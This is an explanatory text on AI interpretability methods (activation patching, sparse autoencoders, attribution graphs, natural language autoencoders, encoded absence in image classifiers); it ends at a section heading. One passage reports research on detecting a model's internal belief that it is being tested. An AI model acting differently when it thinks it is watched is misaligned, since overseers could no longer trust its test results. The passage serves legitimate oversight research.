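In this example, the AND and OR versions of the loan model have the same two units: A is a copy of x₁ and B is a copy of x₂. The clean input is (1,1) and the corrupted input is (0,0).

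| Run | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 1 |
| Clean input, A copied from the corrupted run | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted input, A copied from the clean run | 0 (no effect) | 1 (repaired) |

Corrupting only A breaks AND, which needs both units, but not OR, which needs only one. When both units are corrupted, restoring A repairs OR but not AND. The same holds for B. A researcher who only corrupted single units would conclude that neither unit matters in OR, and one who only restored single units would conclude that neither matters in AND. Running both experiments distinguishes the two models, which the Shapley scores with reference (0,0) could not do because they average the two effects.

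Trained networks often behave like an OR gate, where either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on the "hydra effect", in which a behaviour survives the removal of a seemingly important component because other components compensate. Corrupting A and B together would expose this redundancy, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and testing them all could still miss redundancy among three or more components.

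The result also depends on the corrupted input, much as an attribution depends on its reference input. If the researcher uses (0,1) instead of (0,0), B has the same value in both runs, so patching B can't change anything. A large effect also doesn't show what a component stands for. Patching A shows that the decision depended on A, but A might stand for income or for something else that differed between the two applicants, such as their job titles.

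### Finding units to work with

Researchers can describe a model's steps in terms of concepts only if they find components that correspond to concepts, and the parts of a large language model mostly don't. Chatbots run on transformers, which are networks with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position, using many neurons that each output one number. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

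Most neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so its value alone is ambiguous. But if the activations equal v₁, their dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the first concept. If the first two concepts occur together, the same procedure gives ½, ½ and 0, which identifies both, but at half their strength. The scheme works well only when few concepts are present at once.

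A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing the concepts beforehand. In its standard form it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each zᵢ is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the activations. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

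Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this training rewards internal features for being understandable to people. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, based on what the texts that activate it most have in common. The usual check is whether the label predicts where else the feature will be active. A label that describes something merely correlated with the true trigger can pass that check and then fail on different data.

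A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the network, but does not show how the network computes one set of activations from another. Transcoders address this by imitating an MLP. They read the MLP's input and predict its output, again using a few internal features at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose internal features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l, the internal features are

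aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the MLP output yˡ adds up contributions from the current layer and every earlier one:

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

Training minimises Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² plus a penalty on the number and strength of active internal features. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% (zero would be perfect). The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

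These errors add up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the small model's MLPs with the transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. The replacement was too inaccurate to study in place of the original without correction, so they had to correct it for each prompt.

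### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model's internal features led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. They add these errors back as "error nodes". They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much information flows between token positions, and the divisors that the model used to rescale its activations. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

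With those parts fixed, each internal feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source s to target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_{s→t} is the total weight of all the direct paths between them. If an internal feature for Texas had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards one that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 1.5. The graph draws an arrow for each of these contributions, and even a short prompt can produce millions.

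To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the contributions and rescale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. They multiply the values along each path and add up the paths. If A now stands for the table of rescaled values, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If Texas accounts for 40% of the input to "Austin" and Dallas for 50% of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 20%. Removing nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then manually group nodes with similar meanings and label the groups.

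### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model identified the state and then its capital, or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. An input attribution could show that "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered, but both would also matter if the model had memorised the association.

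In the graph, a group of internal features for Dallas feeds a group for Texas. Another group, for the word "capital", feeds a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a group that promotes "Austin". Other arrows go directly from Dallas to Austin. On this account, the model uses both the two-step route through Texas and the direct route.

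All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model, using labels and groups they had fixed beforehand. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

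In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues identified the model's internal features for California using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This should not have happened if the Texas features had been irrelevant to the answer, or if the model had relied entirely on the shortcut. They made similar substitutions with places that are not US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

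An experiment can agree with a graph without being evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output, such as "Sacramento", where agreement is not guaranteed.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Error nodes have no arrows leading into them, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61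 on replacement, while a graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The graphs also leave out how the model selects where to move information from. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Some transformers predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so its graph would show only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It would omit the search for the earlier "Aunt", which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

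Even a complete graph could describe the wrong mechanism, because the replacement model may reach the same output through different steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version compresses the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it is unfaithful to the original model if these features do reinforce each other across that model's layers.

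Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. One internal feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. An arrow between neighbouring steps is therefore more reliable than a prediction about the end of a long chain, unless researchers test the end of the chain directly.

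Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement of their own method, and they did not choose the prompts at random. Their published cases, including Dallas, come from the successful quarter, and they say that even these describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person can often get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, and follow-up experiments take additional time. That is quick for research but far too slow for a developer who wants to explain each of a million conversations.

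### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, avoid much of that labour by describing an activation in English. Šekrst and Geld explain that researchers take two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short fragments of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an approximation of h, ĥ, from this text. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

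The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each one reads a single layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model.

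This objective doesn't require readable English, so the pair could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can interpret. To prevent this, the Anthropic researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise it for drifting from that style. The descriptions are fluent because of these two measures, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

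Barez and colleagues discuss verbalisers alongside simpler methods called lenses. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens does the same after learning an adjustment for each layer. The Jacobian lens, also from 2026, is named after the matrix of gradients that relates small changes in one set of numbers to changes in another. Barez and colleagues say its purpose is to decode "computational dispositions".

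Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine an NLA that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The score doesn't test the added claim about the activation's role in the computation, since a false claim would score the same if it led to an equally close reconstruction. In the Dallas experiment, by contrast, a wrong account of the Texas group would have predicted the wrong answer after the substitution.

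The NLA paper itself gives them some support. The Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if text close to the right subject helps reconstruction even when it is false. The trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The test covered only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the prompt, and not claims about the model's processing, which people most want from an NLA.

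Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who do not claim that a high score proves a description right, recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means, as they did in their own case studies. One case study follows up a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, before writing the rhyming line. NLA descriptions at the line break of a couplet likewise mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

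This shows that the wording of a description can correspond to something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept that, but rightly point out that the evidence about the state's role came from the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score. How much their objection matters in practice depends on whether such an experiment is available. One is available for a rhyme, but it is much less clear what would confirm an NLA description of the model as believing that someone is testing it. The Anthropic researchers compared test conversations with real ones, edited prompts to make them more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from the supposed belief. The descriptions changed as expected each time. According to Šekrst and Geld, a state that merely registered the artificial style of test prompts would have produced the same results.

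One proposal is for NLA explanations to separate what identifies a state from what the state supposedly does, and to mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. The test can follow the rhyme experiment, by editing the claim, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and, if it does, steering the model with the difference.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

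Intervention is a stricter test than reconstruction, but several accounts of the same behaviour can pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, because either unit alone gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because {A} and {B} are the same size and play identical roles.

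A wider range of interventions does identify the circuit. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but {B} alone would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} matches the full network in every case. This is harder in a large network because nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates, particularly if one pathway takes over from another only on some inputs.

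Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted its activations, or about 45,500 in total.

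Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs true if both results are true. Another computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", and outputs true if either result is true. For each step of an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent it, meaning that replacing those neurons' values with values from another input always had the effect the algorithm predicted. This kind of intervention also resolves the OR example. They found both algorithms in the same network, in 159 different placements, all with perfect scores.

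When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

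These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, and many users would not mind that difference. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both fit perfectly, because the question was which one the network uses. The tasks were also tiny, and when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each extra gate up to four, presumably because less of the network was idle. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

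Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and allow people to control it, so several can be equally good. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make the same predictions. This view works well for a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from refusing harmless questions and has found a component that lets them do so, but less well for an auditor who wants to know which route the model took to its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers who believe there is one true algorithm have the most reason to care about competing explanations, because they need evidence that singles out the true one.

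In the OR example, the network uses both pathways, and something similar may be true in many of these disputes. Lindsey and colleagues write that nearly every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms in parallel, and their Dallas graph includes both the route through Texas and the shortcut. An account that lists both is harder to refute than one that names only one, but it is less useful for predicting which would dominate on a slightly different prompt.

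### Convincing explanations of random networks

A method that finds an explanation wherever it looks provides little evidence for any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical check. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with the same architecture and random weights, and calculate some measure of success T for each, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

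p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If the trained network does better than each of 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. With 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer distinguished positive from negative reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The random copies probably do well because they still receive real words. Their layers scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick out the word "awful". Much of what a probe finds in a trained network may therefore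 already have been in the input.

A third experiment separates the two contributions. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small language model. The word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better towards the end of the network. So the model builds up some representation of geography as it processes a name, but a comparison with guessing would also have attributed the information already in the embeddings to that processing.

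Random weights are only one comparison, and the paper calls passing this test "a low bar". Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained version of the model. Each comparison rules out a different alternative explanation, and several can be run on large models without retraining.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better methods will not make such statistics unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as limits on the complexity of probes and comparisons with random networks, are themselves statistical precautions that researchers adopted one method at a time. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Much of what people do with attribution graphs and NLAs is exploratory, but the resulting hypotheses still need to be tested.

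Comparison with a random network poses less of a problem for the Dallas experiment than for the probes on film reviews. A network with random weights would not complete the prompt with "Austin", let alone switch to "Sacramento" when someone swapped two groups of internal features, so it has no comparable behaviour to explain. A more demanding comparison would use the trained model and intervene equally strongly on features unrelated to California. If "Sacramento" appeared only with the California group, across many prompts of this kind, neither chance nor the strength of the intervention would explain the result well. Even then, the result would establish only that the Texas group is one of the steps behind the answer, not how much the shortcut contributes.

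## When an output depends on something missing from the input

The Dallas experiment traced an answer to concepts in the prompt and to internal features that were active. An output can also depend on a concept that isn't there. The smallest model that behaves this way has a single input c, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and computes

y = 1 − c

Suppose a model outputs "healthy" for a patient only because there is no fluid on the patient's lungs. Whether an attribution method gives the absence of fluid any credit for that output depends on the reference input it compares the patient with.

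| Reference | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | (0 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (−1) dα = 0 | f(0) − f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0 |
| c = 1 | (0 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (−1) dα = 1 | f(0) − f(1) = 1 − 0 = 1 |

If the reference has c = 0, the patient and the reference have the same output, so there is nothing to attribute. If it has c = 1, the whole effect is attributed to c. SHAP averages over the data, so its score falls in between. If a proportion p of patients have fluid, the average output is 1 − p and c scores 1 − (1 − p) = p. When only 5% of patients have fluid, its absence scores 0.05, although adding fluid would still reverse the output.

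The usual advice on choosing a reference makes this problem worse. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that conveys "a complete absence of signal", so that the scores describe the input rather than the reference. For y = 1 − c, that choice hides the dependence on c. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the reference defines what counts as absence, and lists references with a meaningful output of their own among the alternatives. An X-ray that shows fluid would be one such reference.

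Doctors use the absence of a symptom as evidence when they judge whether a sore throat is likely to be bacterial. The Centor score gives one point each for fever, tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck, a discharge on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care* (Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues, 2011) tested the score against 15 studies. A patient with fever, a discharge and no cough has three points and a predicted 31.6% chance of a streptococcal infection. With a cough, she would have two points and a 15.4% chance. British guidelines at the time set three points as the level at which doctors should consider antibiotics, so the absence of a cough can decide the treatment. It is weak evidence on its own, because 74% of patients with the infection had no cough, but so did about half of those without the infection.

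A model that uses the Centor score has an input for coughing, so we can explain its output by comparing the patient with a reference patient who coughs. In an X-ray, fluid is a pattern across many pixels rather than a single input, and a healthy image contains no fluid pixels to credit for the output.

### What counts as an encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, in *What is Missing?*, define encoded absence by an intervention on the input. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if

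z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

A network can make a unit respond to the absence of a concept by giving it a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept. The unit also needs positive input, because otherwise a ReLU unit would stay at zero whether or not the concept was present. In z = ReLU(a − c), where a detects lungs and c detects fluid, the unit is active only for lungs without fluid. The positive input can also be an average over the previous layer or a constant, like the 1 in y = 1 − c.

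Under this definition, any drop in activation counts, however small, and the concept can be any family of input patterns with the same effect, even one that nobody could name.

A model that encodes the absence of a feature is different from one that has no concept of that feature. If the "healthy" output falls when fluid appears, the classifier must compute something that tracks fluid. A classifier with no representation of fluid might also label the healthy X-ray "healthy", but its label would stay the same when fluid appeared. The healthy X-ray and its label are therefore not enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

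### Why standard methods miss it, and two remedies

Attribution methods can give a negative score to a concept that lowers an output, but only if the concept is in the input. Images of healthy lungs rarely contain fluid, so explaining the "healthy" output on those images will almost never reveal that fluid lowers it. Many methods also discard the sign of the score.

Visualisation can also miss a dependence on something absent. To find out what a unit detects, researchers often search for the images or image patches that activate it most. For z = ReLU(a − c), the search returns images of lungs without fluid, as it would for a plain lung detector.

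Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each method. Their non-target attribution explains the output for one class on images from other classes, which are more likely to contain the suppressing concept. In the minimal model, this means explaining y for a patient with c = 1. With the reference c = 0, integrated gradients then gives

(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (−1) dα = −1

so the same reference that gave a score of zero for the healthy patient now reveals the dependence. For visualisation, they search for the input that minimises the unit's activation. They measure the activation before ReLU, so that negative values remain visible.

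Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation is new. Some adversarial attacks already use the gradient of a class other than the predicted one, and Olah and colleagues minimised activations in 2017. Hesse and colleagues' contribution is to interpret the results as evidence about missing concepts.

In one earlier attempt to explain absences, *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues looked for what must be "minimally and necessarily absent" for a classification to hold. A handwritten 3, for example, is a 3 partly because it lacks the strokes that would close it into an 8. They tested the method on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity. Hesse and colleagues object that in the digit images an absence is a black pixel, whereas in a photograph a black pixel may be part of an object.

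Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the remedies on a small network they built by hand, based on a model of motion detection in flies. Its output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. Integrated gradients and the most activating patches highlighted only the left-to-right motion. Non-target attribution gave the right-to-left motion a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion.

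They trained the other network to tell whether an image of 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels also contained a green one. Its "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. (A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in an image.) Standard attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels, and non-target attribution found the green one. A counterfactual method, which swaps parts of two images until the label changes, also found the green pixel but could not show whether the network used its presence, its absence or both.

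### Tests on photograph classifiers

Hesse and colleagues then looked for encoded absences in three standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each unit in the final layer before the classification step, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

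| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches suppressed the units far more than random ones did, at least in VGG19 and ResNet-50. The figures for ViT-B/16, a transformer, use a different measure of activation. Hesse and colleagues also tried patches from an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which labels some units with a logical "NOT", but these had no more effect than random patches. "NOT" there means only that a unit's active regions don't overlap with a concept, which is a correlation and need not involve suppression.

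Compared with random patches, the least activating patches significantly changed the activation of all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absence is a systematic property of these models. This is true by their definition, but the counts are less striking than they look because they include any statistically significant effect and the researchers chose the patches for their low activation. In a network with many negative weights, we should expect at least one patch from thousands of photographs to suppress any given unit.

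A better test is whether suppression changes the model's predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted near the border the eight patches that activated it least. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog can add evidence for that breed as well as suppress evidence for the right one. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, predictions changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so most of the 84% came from added evidence. Suppression still had a measurable effect, which the test may underestimate because the patches targeted only one channel per photograph.

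Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of certain features helps models separate similar classes. For instance, one channel that supports "Border collie" responds to features of that breed and is suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large dog. They illustrate the pattern with three channels, showing three hand-picked patches from the eight least activating ones for each channel, for clarity. They also publish all eight patches for two of these channels, and these show several different concepts.

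### Removing a bias that works through absence

In a public dataset of skin photographs, many of the images of benign lesions contain a colourful patch. A classifier can learn to predict "benign" from the patch rather than the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image but no malignant one.

A standard correction penalises any attribution to the patch for the correct output during training. Since only benign images have patches, the penalty applies only to the "benign" output. The patch can still lower the "malignant" output, so the classifier can treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalise the patch's attribution for both outputs. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

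| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images | Malignant images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 99% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on the correct output | 92% | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| Unbiased data | – | 81% | – | – |

Penalising both outputs helps, and the same ordering holds for a vision transformer and for training data with a weaker bias. The test images behind the match at 81% contain no patches, so the match shows only that the classifier no longer needs one, although Hesse and colleagues take it as a sign that they removed the bias. When a malignant lesion has a patch beside it, the corrected classifier still calls it benign 57% of the time.

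Nobody would have learned this from the attribution scores. In images of malignant lesions with patches, the patch's share of the attribution fell from 47% without correction to 8% with both penalties. Training had pushed this score down, so it is probably a poor measure of the patch's remaining influence. The correction also requires a mask that marks the patch in each training image, so somebody must already know about the shortcut.

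### What a negative score proves

Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative attribution alone does not prove that the network encodes a concept's absence. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and reading a negative score as suppression assumes that removing the concept would leave something neutral in its place, but in a photograph something else always fills the space.

Their own measurements show how common negative scores are. In ResNet-50, photographs containing a channel's least activating patches had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for randomly chosen photographs. On malignant skin images, the figure was 927 without a patch and 1,469 with one inserted, so nearly two thirds of the negative attribution was present before the patch was added. Some of that baseline may reflect other suppressing concepts, but the scores don't show how much.

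The activations are better evidence. Inserting the colourful patch reduced the average "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, and inserting a green pixel in the small network reduced the "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11. Each experiment tests the definition almost directly, although the inserted patch or pixel also covers what was underneath it. A negative score is therefore a reason to run this kind of experiment, with random patches as a control.

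### What internal methods add

In the green-pixel network, the dependence is visible in the weights, but larger networks have too many negative weights to find it that way. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that combine word senses using positive and negative weights, with 45% of the total weight negative. Removing the subtraction from the largest of them raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 20 to 376. Yet a model trained without negative weights was only about one point worse. The increase shows that the trained parts had adapted to one another, but it doesn't show that predicting text requires subtraction, or which missing concept mattered for a given word.

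Superposition also makes negative weights harder to interpret. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies images that excite and inhibit the same unit at once, and reports that vision networks also use negative weights to fit more concepts than they have units. Such a weight may only cancel interference between two overlapping directions, as ReLU did for the three concepts stored in two neurons. In that case, a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the unit responds when the concept is absent.

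Activation patching can test a suspected dependence on a missing concept if the researcher patches that concept in. Suppose c in y = 1 − c is now an internal unit. Switching it off on a healthy X-ray changes nothing because it is already at zero, but copying in its value from an X-ray with fluid changes y from 1 to 0. A researcher who only removed components, as many searches for circuits do, would conclude that c does not affect the output.

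Attribution graphs have the same limitation, because an inactive internal feature contributes zero however large its weight is. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies these graphs to models that take both images and text, and it also includes only active features. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they suspect it matters, but they may have millions to choose from.

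One way to narrow the choice is to compare two inputs that differ in the suspected concept and look for internal features active on only one of them. Recognition is a good candidate for this approach. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a language model recognises an entity, including some that respond when it does not know an athlete or a film. Steering with these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it did know. When an output depends on the model not recognising a name in the prompt, scores for the words alone would not identify the cause.

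Comparing inputs in this way only works if someone has already thought of the concept to test, such as recognition or fluid. Minimising a unit's activation does not require this, so it can suggest concepts that nobody had considered. But a search through a hospital's archive can only return patches from that archive, and a person still has to work out what concept those patches share before anyone can test it.

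## Why a model fails on particular inputs

Suppose the X-ray classifier keeps missing pneumonia in patients with pacemakers. Someone who asks why may be asking about the image, the network or the training data. Part of the image, perhaps the pacemaker's metal casing, may have caused the error. Inside the network, a unit may respond to metal and lower the "pneumonia" output. In the training data, nearly all the images with pacemakers may have come from routine heart check-ups of people with healthy lungs. All of these answers can be true at once, and they suggest different repairs, such as masking the pacemaker, changing the network or collecting more images.

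Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations deal with the input, probes, patching and attribution graphs with the internal steps, and influence functions with the training data. Reading a few hundred failures and looking for what they have in common takes much less work than these methods.

### The smallest change that corrects the output

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen different output. For a failure, it is the smallest change that would have made the model get the answer right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. They look for an input x′ that minimises

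λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want and d measures the distance from the original input x. They increase λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a loan model approves applicants whose score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, is at least zero, and one applicant scores −5. If d is the straight-line distance, the smallest change that gets her approved is

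5 × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (0.6, 0.8)

If d is the sum of the changes to each input feature, the smallest change that works is to raise x₂ alone by 1.25. Either change would get her the loan, but the advice is different. Measuring x₁ in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would change the answer again.

Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on x′, which is an advantage over attribution scores. But the smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is usually noise too faint to see. Adding it would correct the label on the X-ray without helping the radiologist understand the error. Researchers therefore limit the search to changes that people can recognise, such as removing an object or rewording a phrase, so they can find only the causes that those changes cover.

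### Which training examples taught the error

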